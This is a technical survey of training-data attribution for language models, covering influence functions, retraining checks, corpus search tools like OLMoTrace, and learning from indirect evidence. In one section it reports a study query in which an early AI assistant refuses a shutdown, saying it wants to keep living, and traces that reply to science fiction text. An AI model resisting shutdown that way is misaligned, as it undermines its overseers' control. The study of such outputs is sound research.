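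With this approach, the researchers searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that half as many would usually be enough to find ten sequences as influential as the top ten from TF-IDF. But they searched only a fraction of the corpus and probably missed more influential passages. They also calculated influence only through the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the parameters, not through the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

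### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest models anyone had applied them to were image models with 300 million parameters. Many of the queries came from conversations with an early AI assistant made by Anthropic.

In one of these, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to a shutdown. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and wants to continue. The researchers measured this query as the log-probability of the reply given the user's message:

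q(θ) = log p(reply | message, θ)

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave and Hal, the ship's computer, says it is sorry they cannot stay. The next described a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake. Both passages shared few words with the reply but concerned survival or the end of something. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America and one about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". These shared little with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing".

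Other queries showed the same change with model size, including a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. For the smallest model, an influential sequence came from a lawsuit over clips meant to hold up a lift. For the largest, the top sequences were a solution to a trigonometry problem and a worked calculation of how many friends people have on average. The researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. The ten English sequences with the most influence on the original query had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. For simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the answer.

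As models grow, influential passages may be harder to recognise, because connecting a dying traveller to a chatbot's refusal takes more interpretation than noticing a shared phrase. The published examples also look tidier than the raw rankings. Grosse and colleagues left out sequences whose influence was concentrated almost entirely in a few tokens because these often seemed irrelevant, though they could not tell whether such sequences were errors or real influences.

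The influence scores were heavy-tailed, meaning most sequences had little influence and a few had far more. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. But even the top sequences had small effects. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means an increase of about 10 percent. In the eight queries plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. The assistant's replies therefore seem to have come from the combined effect of a great many passages. By contrast, for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training photographs was enough to change the model's answer.

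The sources were less varied for famous quotations. When the researchers used passages such as the opening of *Anna Karenina* as queries, the most influential training sequences always contained the quotation. Since the method could detect such clear copying and found none in the assistant's ordinary replies, this is some evidence that those replies were not clearly copied, although the method could have missed subtler copying.

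Grosse and colleagues also found that influence depends on word order. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and tested a prompt whose completion was the name. Made-up training sentences had a strong influence if they mentioned the office before the name, even when the wording varied. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Similarly, text with English before Mandarin influenced an English-to-Mandarin translation query, but swapping the languages reduced its influence by at least a factor of ten.

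One possible reason is that a language model processes the preceding words mainly in its lower layers and predicts the exact next word in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" would then change how the model processes the name, but not how it predicts the name. Influence functions cover only small changes around the finished model, so this experiment does not show whether a full training run could teach the connection in both directions.

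Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the largest model. When the researchers restricted the calculation to the middle layers, the most influential sequences were related to the query by topic. With only the upper or lower layers, they tended to share the query's exact words. Many earlier studies used only the last layer to save computation, which would miss much of this influence.

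All of these results apply to models that had only been pretrained. The assistant that wrote the replies was larger and had also been fine-tuned. The science fiction passages may therefore help explain why the assistant could produce such a reply, but not why it produced that reply rather than another. Nobody removed the passages and repeated pretraining to see whether the reply became less likely.

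### Checking the estimates by retraining

Retraining checks are possible on smaller models, and EK-FAC has done badly in them. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions paired with answers. They then removed random 1 percent portions of the data, retrained, and measured the loss on exam questions. Their own method, MAGIC, had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. Both methods' predictions were also off by more than a factor of ten.

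As on CIFAR-10, the comparison favours MAGIC, because MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular run. But how a document affected an existing model is also a question about one particular run, so the result is a reason to treat EK-FAC's rankings for the 52-billion-parameter model as leads to investigate, not as established causes.

MAGIC works backward through training. At each step, it reloads the saved state, calculates how much each example in that batch contributed, and carries the remaining effect back to the previous step. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* notes that one pass gives predictions for every possible set of removed examples. However, that pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. If pretraining takes two months, a single query would take six to ten months on the same hardware.

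Computing is not the only difficulty. *MathaMAGICal* tested whether MAGIC works for a language model's whole training run. The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, on half web text and half arithmetic that they had generated themselves. The arithmetic came in four families:

- worked examples, which set out each step of a calculation
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
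- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in sentences
- code traces, which write them as lines of a program

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none, and the 152-million-parameter model learned to solve all 200.

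For the 86-million-parameter model, calculating influence over the full run failed numerically. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each step. Over 30,518 steps, even the smaller rate multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, which is beyond the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and almost 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Repeating the calculation with a cap on this quantity gave a finite score for every block of text, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, neither of which was reliably better than chance.

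The estimates were much more accurate over short stretches of training. The researchers took the 152-million-parameter model at four points, from before it could solve any test problems to when it could solve most of them. From each point they trained it for another 100 steps and estimated the influence of only the text in those steps. They checked the estimates by removing 1 percent of the text and repeating the 100 steps, 48 times for each point. The LDS ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In separate tests on the smaller model, the LDS fell to about zero with 400-step stretches, but the batch size also changed, so length may not be the only cause.

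Each 100-step stretch used about 13 million tokens of new text, compared with 3 billion for the full run. So the method can identify which recent text affected a model, but not how that effect compares with the effect of everything it had learned before.

Accurate scores were also specific to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes), the new ranking of the same blocks was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09.

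Patterns across whole families did carry over. Worked examples and primitive facts consistently appeared among the highest and lowest 5 percent of scores two to three times as often as expected from their share of the text. Individual blocks therefore had strong effects in opposite directions, and the average effect of a block was close to zero. Yet when the researchers deleted worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 126 after they deleted primitive facts and 148 after they deleted the same amount of text as the worked examples at random. Worked examples had the same format as the test, so some of their importance may come from teaching the model how to set out its answer.

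These models are tiny by current standards and learned an artificial task, but the results suggest reading the shutdown query more cautiously. If a developer repeated pretraining with a different random seed, the scene with Hal might no longer rank near the top, even if science fiction about computers remained influential as a group. Finding such groups requires knowing which group each text belongs to. The *MathaMAGICal* team knew the family of every arithmetic block because they had generated it, whereas a web corpus has no such labels unless someone adds them.

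### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of methods that follow the course of training into three groups: formulas that do not match how the model was trained, mathematical approximations, and hardware effects such as rounding. The hardware effects were relatively small.

The most important mismatch was the optimiser, because most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current batch. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. Removing an example therefore changes both the step that used it and the averages that affect later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the influence calculation that accounts for this.

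To test it, they removed an example from the one step that used it, replayed the rest of training, and recorded the change in loss on other data. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried. The learning rate is the step size η in the basic training rule.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
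|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions with answers | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions with answers | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The handwritten digits are as cleanly labelled as training data get, but they have both the lowest correlation in the last column and one of the highest. Only the learning rate changed between those two results, so the training method can matter a great deal even when the data stay the same. The Wikipedia text has no labels, and its correlations are higher than those for the instructions with answers. However, the models and learning rates also differ between datasets, so the table cannot show that labels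 make no difference.

A larger learning rate makes each step longer, so a straight-line approximation of the step is less accurate. These errors add up over the rest of training. Accordingly, Deng and colleagues found that estimates were better for examples the model saw near the end of training than for those it saw early. This is consistent with the failure of full-run estimates in *MathaMAGICal*, and it suggests that what a language model learned in the first weeks of pretraining is harder to trace than what it learned later.

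*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes a way to avoid approximating the curvature. Starting from the finished model, a program takes many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty keeps the parameters from drifting too far. This produces a sample of slightly different models. The program records the loss on the training example and the value of the query for each one, and then calculates

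I(z, q) = −Cov(ℓ(z, θ), q(θ))

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose q is the loss on a test sentence. If the models that do badly on the training example also tend to do badly on the test sentence, the covariance is positive, and giving the training example more weight should improve the model's prediction of the sentence.

The Bayesian method works with any kind of layer, while EK-FAC handles only some. It can also score every pair of tokens at once. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". EK-FAC is more efficient for large numbers of queries because most of its computation goes into the initial fit. In retraining tests, the Bayesian method was about as accurate as the best versions of the classical formula. But its noisy steps may not sample the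 nearby models fairly, and researchers have no firm basis for choosing how far the models may drift, which partly determines what the score means.

### Fine-tuning and changes during pretraining

The shutdown study left a gap between the pretraining data and the assistant that gave the answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the formula to cover both stages. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters fairly close to where pretraining left them. A pretraining example then affects the final answer in two steps: it moves the pretrained parameters, and this shifts the point around which fine-tuning settles. Apart from a constant factor, its influence is

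I(z, q) = −∇q(θ_ft)ᵀ · (H_ft + α · Id)⁻¹ · H_pt⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ_pt)

Here "pt" marks quantities from pretraining, "ft" marks quantities from fine-tuning, and α sets how strongly the formula ties the two sets of parameters together. Bao and colleagues approximate both curvature matrices with EK-FAC.

This formula did better than the one-stage version on their own test of tracing facts to pretraining text. They also applied it to dolly-v2-3b, a public model fine-tuned to follow instructions. To save computation, they scored only pretraining passages similar in meaning to the query, so they might never have scored a passage like the one about the man in the desert. A fact-tracing test also differs from a retraining check, because a passage can contain a fact without being the reason the model learned it. The derivation assumes a fixed fine-tuning dataset, which makes it hard to extend to reinforcement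 learning, where the model generates the text it learns from.

The methods so far all need a query. This includes LoGra, a recent technique for applying influence functions to large language models, and TrackStar, which traces facts to pretraining text. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, instead measured how far each piece of text moved a model towards its own final parameters, θ*. The contribution of a training step is the fall in squared distance:

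contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

They divided this among the examples in each batch and applied it to 18 versions of the Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Text related to literature contributed relatively more early in training, and text about science and technology contributed more later. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds. In a version with 1.4 billion parameters, almost every sampled example moved the model towards its final state during the first half of training, but by the end 8 to 10 percent moved it away.

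The scores rely on checkpoints because nobody had saved the parameters after every step. To test this approximation, Nishida and colleagues repeated three parts of the smallest model's training, this time saving the parameters after each step. The rank correlation between the approximate and exact contributions was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. The early part of the pattern is therefore less certain than the rest.

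Contribution in this sense also differs from influence on a model's outputs, because two models can have distant parameters and behave similarly, or have close parameters and behave differently. When the researchers used a TracIn-style score to measure effects on the model's loss in particular subjects, whether the shift from literature to science appeared depended on the subject they chose.

The study was possible because Pythia's developers had released 154 checkpoints for each model, along with the training data in the order it was used in training. An investigator with the corpus but no record of that order could not tell whether a passage was used early or late.

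## Matching an output to training text, and why a match is not a cause

An investigator who has the training corpus can also search it for the words of an output instead of computing gradients. The search takes seconds, and anyone can read the results. Suppose a chatbot tells a gardener to water tomatoes deeply twice a week, and a forum post in the corpus gives that advice word for word. The match doesn't show that the model learned the advice from the post, because thousands of other documents may give similar advice, and the model might have produced the same output without training on this one.

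### Supporting text and influential text

Researchers use the word "attribution" for both of these relationships. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. A corroborative source backs up what the model said, whether with the same words, a paraphrase, or information from which the statement follows. If it is in the training data, it is supporting text. A contributive source is a training example that influenced the output, which makes it influential text.

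A source that supports an answer supports it no matter which model gave it. If two models give the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, the same astronomy page supports both answers, even if neither model trained on it. Whether the page influenced an answer, however, depends on the particular model and on everything else in its training data.

Most influence methods measure a change in loss, which can be large even when the meaning of the answer stays the same. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the meanings of the answers. If a model trained without the astronomy page answers "3,475,000 meters", the page did not contribute in this sense, because only the units have changed. The page did contribute if the new answer is "at least 3,000 kilometers", which is less precise. Comparing meanings is closer to what most people want to know, but it requires an answer from a model retrained without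 each source.

Sources that support an output and training text that influenced it are useful for different purposes. A lawyer checking a document that a model drafted needs sources that support what it says, and these can be newer than the model's training data. A developer who wants to stop a model from repeating a false claim needs to know which training text influenced that output.

### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

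*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds parts of a response that appear word for word in the model's training data. The tool searches after the model has answered, unlike systems that retrieve documents for the model to use in its answer. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, one of Ai2's open models, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

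Reading all this text for each response would take far too long, so the team built a sorted index in advance. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end of the corpus. If the corpus were only "the cat sat on the mat", its suffixes in alphabetical order would be:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Sorting puts every occurrence of a phrase in one block, as with the two suffixes that begin with "the". To find a phrase, the program compares it with the middle entry of the list, rules out the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Each step halves the list, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

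The same search also finds partial matches. Suppose the response contains "the cat sat quietly". The corpus does not contain this phrase, but the search ends where the phrase would belong, between the last two entries. The program compares the phrase with those two entries and finds that the longest match from this starting point is "the cat sat". It therefore needs one search for each starting position in the response, rather than one for every possible phrase, and it can run these searches in parallel.

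Most matches are uninteresting, so the program then narrows them down:

1. It discards matches that cross the end of a sentence or a line, and any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long matches with unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match, choosing at random if there are more.
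4. It ranks the documents by BM25, a keyword score that gives extra weight to rare words, using the user's prompt and the response as the search terms.

In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds. The team had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Many of the documents were therefore only loosely relevant.

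The team suggests several uses for the tool. A user can follow a claim about Seattle's Space Needle to a web page and judge whether the page is reliable. The tool also matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to hobbit fan fiction, and a step in a mathematics solution to an example in the post-training data. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) presented the tool to the public as a way to inspect where a model "may have learned" certain word sequences.

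The OLMoTrace team warns users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that it is true. The team expects matching text to be influential in many cases, but did not test this. When Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3, Ai2 made a stronger claim, telling users that the tool shows "not only what the model is doing, but why".

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) illustrates the difference in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, where he asked the model for a conference biography of himself. It falsely wrote that he had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a document about someone else. None of the documents he saw had anything to do with him. The search had worked as designed, but an invented fact may have no supporting text to find.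 Matching is therefore least useful for such errors, which are among those people most want explained.

Text matching also can't trace an ability that has no particular wording. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who used influence functions to investigate where a model's social reasoning, its ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions, came from.

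### Removing the matching text

A long exact match seems like the strongest evidence that the training text caused the output, since a model is unlikely to produce 25 particular tokens in a row by chance. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining models in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.

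The researchers deleted these sequences from the training data, trained new models from scratch and repeated the test. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 percent of the sequences. Stricter filters also deleted passages that shared a shorter run of tokens with a sequence. The strictest filter deleted any passage that shared a run of just five tokens, and models trained on the remaining data completed about 1 percent of the sequences.

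The researchers then took a random sample of the sequences that the new models could still complete and searched the original data for similar text. For every sequence, they found near-copies with small differences that the filter had missed. As the filters became stricter, the sequences that models could still complete were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that exact text.

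For these sequences, near-copies were enough to produce the output without an exact match, so an investigator who found one copy with OLMoTrace and removed it might see no change. But after the researchers removed the exact copies, the new models failed to complete 60 percent or more of the sequences, which suggests that long matches often matter. Some of these failures may reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

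Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the main result in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences, although none of them appeared word for word in its training data. To save compute, they ran this experiment and nine others in a single training run, and found that interactions between the experiments were negligible.

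Searching for matches can also miss a cause. In another experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on damaged copies of a recent text, such as a news article or blog post, of about 1,000 characters. They replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different tokens each time. After training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original exactly. A search of the fine-tuning data for the original passage would find nothing, even though the model learned the text from the damaged copies. The researchers damaged these copies on purpose, but excerpts and transcripts with spelling mistakes change a text in similar ways.

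Near duplicates occur in labelled photo collections as well as web corpora, and they made up many of the most influential pairs that Feldman and Zhang found in such collections.

### Tracing facts instead of wording

Models often state a fact in words that no training document uses. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for methods that find the sentences that taught a model a fact. The benchmark uses T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia text annotated with the facts each sentence expresses, so the researchers knew which sentences a method should find.

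They scored methods by mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1/rank(q)

Here Q is the set of queries and rank(q) is the position of the first correct sentence in the method's list for query q. A correct sentence in first place counts as 1, and one in fourth place counts as ¼.

Calculating influence for every sentence would have taken too much computing, so the team gave each method a shortlist. It contained all the correct sentences for the query and 300 wrong candidates: the 100 best keyword matches, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 chosen completely at random. Even on this shortlist, BM25 scored 0.78 without using the model. The best method that did use the model combined TracIn with a comparison of the model's internal activity, and it scored 0.68.

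The order reversed when the team used invented facts and varied the names, so that "entity-4" in a question might appear as "IV-entity" in the training text. TracIn then scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Some of keyword search's lead on real facts therefore came from questions that shared words with their sources. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply when an automatic paraphraser reworded the questions.

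### The TrackStar study

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared each query with every training passage rather than only a shortlist. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, which they divided into 365 million passages, and made the comparisons with their method, TrackStar.

TrackStar is a form of influence function that does most of its work in advance. For each passage, it takes these steps:

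1. It calculates the gradient of the loss and divides each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
3. It applies an approximate curvature correction. This also plays down features that all the queries share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
4. It scales the result to length one, because otherwise long passages with large gradients would rank highly for unrelated queries.

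The influence score is the dot product of the results for the passage and the query:

score(z, q) = g(z) · g(q)

The stored results for all of C4 take up 87 terabytes. For each new query, the program computes the query's gradient and compares it with each stored result, without recalculating the passages' gradients.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". C4 has no annotations showing which passages state a fact, so they used another language model to judge whether a passage did. A manual check found that this model had a false positive rate of 13 percent and a false negative rate of 11 percent.

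The researchers could not repeat pretraining without each passage, so they measured influence with what they call a tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one extra step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Method, searching all of C4 | MRR for supporting text | Facts with supporting text in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
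|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similarity of meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| TrackStar without the curvature correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar without the curvature correction or scaling | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much. In a separate test on 19.6 million annotated Wikipedia sentences, those that T-REx marks as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar chose.

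One prompt asked what Disneyland is named after. For the answer "Walt Disney", TrackStar's top passage began "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw". The passage does not mention Disney, but it may strengthen the general pattern that places are named after people with similar names. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit is harder to explain, because it was a listing for podcasts about games and comics. Some of the gap between support and influence may therefore come from errors in TrackStar.

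Sometimes a passage that matches an output also influenced it, and finding that passage can help explain an apparent mistake. The model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the dataset gave Australia as the answer. The passage TrackStar ranked highest described the Victoria Park in London, so the question was ambiguous and the model's answer was reasonable.

The tail-patch test measures which passages would change the finished model most, and these may not be the passages it originally learned from. A passage may have taught the model a fact early in training but have little effect now because the model already knows it. In the Wikipedia test, TrackStar's sentences raised the probability by 1.42 points for facts the model got wrong and by 0.69 for facts it got right. The test also favours TrackStar, which ranks passages by their gradients at the same point in training where the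 test's extra step begins.

Chang and colleagues also found that influence and support aligned more closely as models improved. TrackStar ranked supporting text higher in larger models and later in training, which they interpret as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. If so, the gap between influence and support may shrink as models advance, but it had not disappeared in their largest model, as the Wikipedia sentences show. The trend could also be partly because better models have less noisy gradients, which would make TrackStar more accurate.

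This trend differs from the result for the shutdown query that Grosse and colleagues studied, where influential passages shared fewer words with the reply as models grew. The kind of output probably explains the difference, since a single sentence can state which country a college is in, but no sentence states that an assistant should refuse to be shut down.

### From a shortlist to a whole corpus

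Chang and colleagues also tested TRAK, the older method that approximates a network by a logistic regression. When they replicated the test with 300 wrong candidates per query, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001.

A shortlist is a form of curation, because someone has used labels to make sure it contains the right answers and few wrong ones. Labelled datasets often make this easy. For the tiger that a model called a cheetah, the shortlist comes from those two categories. A web corpus has no such categories to draw from, so a method that works well on a shortlist may be useless for tracing a chatbot's answer.

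The long list consisted of annotated Wikipedia sentences, so it had more candidates but was no less curated. TRAK's sharp drop therefore doesn't measure how much harder raw data are to trace. Chang and colleagues also attribute the drop largely to TRAK not scaling gradients to a common length and applying one of its corrections to a whole example instead of to each token. In a separate comparison, changing only how that correction was applied raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122. TrackStar reached 0.365 on the same 19.6 million sentences.

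TrackStar's score was only slightly lower, at 0.338, on the 365 million passages of C4. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because C4 may contain more passages that support each fact and because a model judged the C4 passages. Still, the scores give little reason to think that raw web text alone makes the method fail. But the missing annotations clearly made the results harder to check.

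### Sources and look-alikes

Even a search for supporting text can pick out the wrong document, one that closely resembles the source but lacks the crucial fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test for this error in *DataDignity*. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that do not exist, then continued training nine open models on them. Because the articles were invented, the models could not have learned their contents elsewhere.

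The team also wrote paraphrases of each article, and "anti-documents" that kept its topic, names and style but removed or changed the facts needed to answer questions about it. They asked each model questions about the articles, both directly and in four altered forms, such as a role-play or a question surrounded by irrelevant text. A search method succeeded if its top ten results included the article or another version that kept the facts.

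Li and colleagues tested eleven standard search methods and picked the best one separately for each case. Even so, the best methods succeeded 37.3 percent of the time, averaged over all the models and forms of question. The success rate was 55.7 percent for direct questions but only 12.0 percent for questions that approached the subject indirectly. The team then trained a ranking model to match responses with their sources and reject anti-documents. It succeeded 52.2 percent of the time overall, but only 17.7 percent of the time on indirect questions.

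The ranking model learned from responses whose correct sources the team already knew, and it searched only a few thousand articles and their variants. Neither condition holds for an ordinary web corpus. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the response, but does not prove that the document caused it. The models had trained on the paraphrases as well as the original articles, so even a correct result cannot show which version they learned the fact from.

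## How models learn from text that never states what they learn

When a corpus contains an article and several paraphrases of it, a model may learn the article's facts from all of them. Removing one version then changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might keep the model from learning the facts. A model can also learn a pattern from sentences that do not contain it, or a habit from a few words in an otherwise ordinary document. In each case the output depends on the training data, but no single passage accounts for it.

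### Many copies, little influence each

The line through the origin from the leave-one-out example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the training data contain ten copies of the point (3, 6), along with (1, 1) and (2, 2). The best slope is Σxy / Σx² = 185/95, or about 1.947. It changes as follows when copies of (3, 6) are removed:

| Copies of (3, 6) left | Best slope | Change from ten copies |
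|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.947 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.942 | −0.006 |
| 5 | 1.900 | −0.047 |
| 2 | 1.783 | −0.165 |
| 1 | 1.643 | −0.305 |
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.947 |

Adding up the effects of removing each of the ten copies separately gives a predicted change in the slope of about 0.055. The actual change is 17 times larger. Most of it comes from removing the last copy, which moves the slope by 0.643, over a hundred times as much as removing the first, even though the copies are identical.

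The influence function has the same problem. It predicts a change of about 0.005 for each copy, because the model already fits the copies well and the formula divides by the curvature of all twelve points. Correcting each copy for its leverage gives the exact effect of removing that copy alone, but the ten corrected effects still add up to only 0.055. Getting the right answer requires treating the copies as a group and dividing their combined gradient by the curvature of the two remaining points, which is 5, instead of the curvature of all twelve, which is 95. This is only possible if we know which examples belong together, which is easy to tell for exact copies but not for paraphrases.

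*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* warns developers not to treat the sum of document scores as the effect of those documents as a group. It adds that scoring larger groups does not fully solve the problem, because a broad group can hide opposing effects.

A collection that looks free of repetition can still contain a lot of it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) examined a large sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text whose makers had reported negligible duplication. Keeping only the first occurrence of each sentence reduced the sample from 341 million sentences to 163 million. Much of the repeated text was boilerplate from patent claims and government filings, which can recur in documents that are otherwise different. Labelled photo collections also contain near duplicates, but finding every version of the same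 information is probably harder in web text.

### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

A model can learn a fact or pattern from direct evidence, which is training examples that contain it, or from indirect evidence, which is examples that teach it without containing it. Grammar is convenient for studying the difference because a program can search a corpus for a particular construction. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed the direct evidence for various constructions and found that language models could still learn them. The models must have learned them from other sentences, but the experiment did not show which ones.

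In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find those sentences. They trained five small language models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested 15 grammatical patterns with minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. In one pair, the grammatical sentence was "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the ungrammatical one ended in "herself" instead. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

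Whether a model passes is a yes-or-no result, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers measured how strongly it preferred the right sentence:

m = log p(grammatical) − log p(ungrammatical)

They then used −log σ(m) as the query, where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This query gives more weight to pairs on which the model is wrong or unsure. They estimated the curvature with EK-FAC. For each pattern, they ranked the training sentences by influence, used handwritten rules to exclude those containing the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

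They removed these sentences and retrained the model from scratch, with the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs. None of the comparison sentences contained the pattern, according to the rules. The table gives average accuracy on new pairs for seven of the 15 patterns, where guessing would score 50 percent.

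| Pattern | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without keyword matches | Without influential indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Verb agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Passive verbs | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| "ever" and similar words after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
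| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| "themselves" or "herself" after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

For every pattern and model, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's evidence lowered it by only 0.3 points.

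The largest losses need a cautious reading. A model that had merely forgotten a pattern would probably score near 50 percent, whereas one that scores 6.3 percent consistently prefers the wrong sentence. The models had barely learned this pattern even before the data was removed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases removing data may change the models' preferences about the artificial test sentences rather than their grasp of grammar. On the seven patterns where the original models scored above 85 percent, the extra losses were smaller, at 3.2 to 11.7 points, but more convincing.

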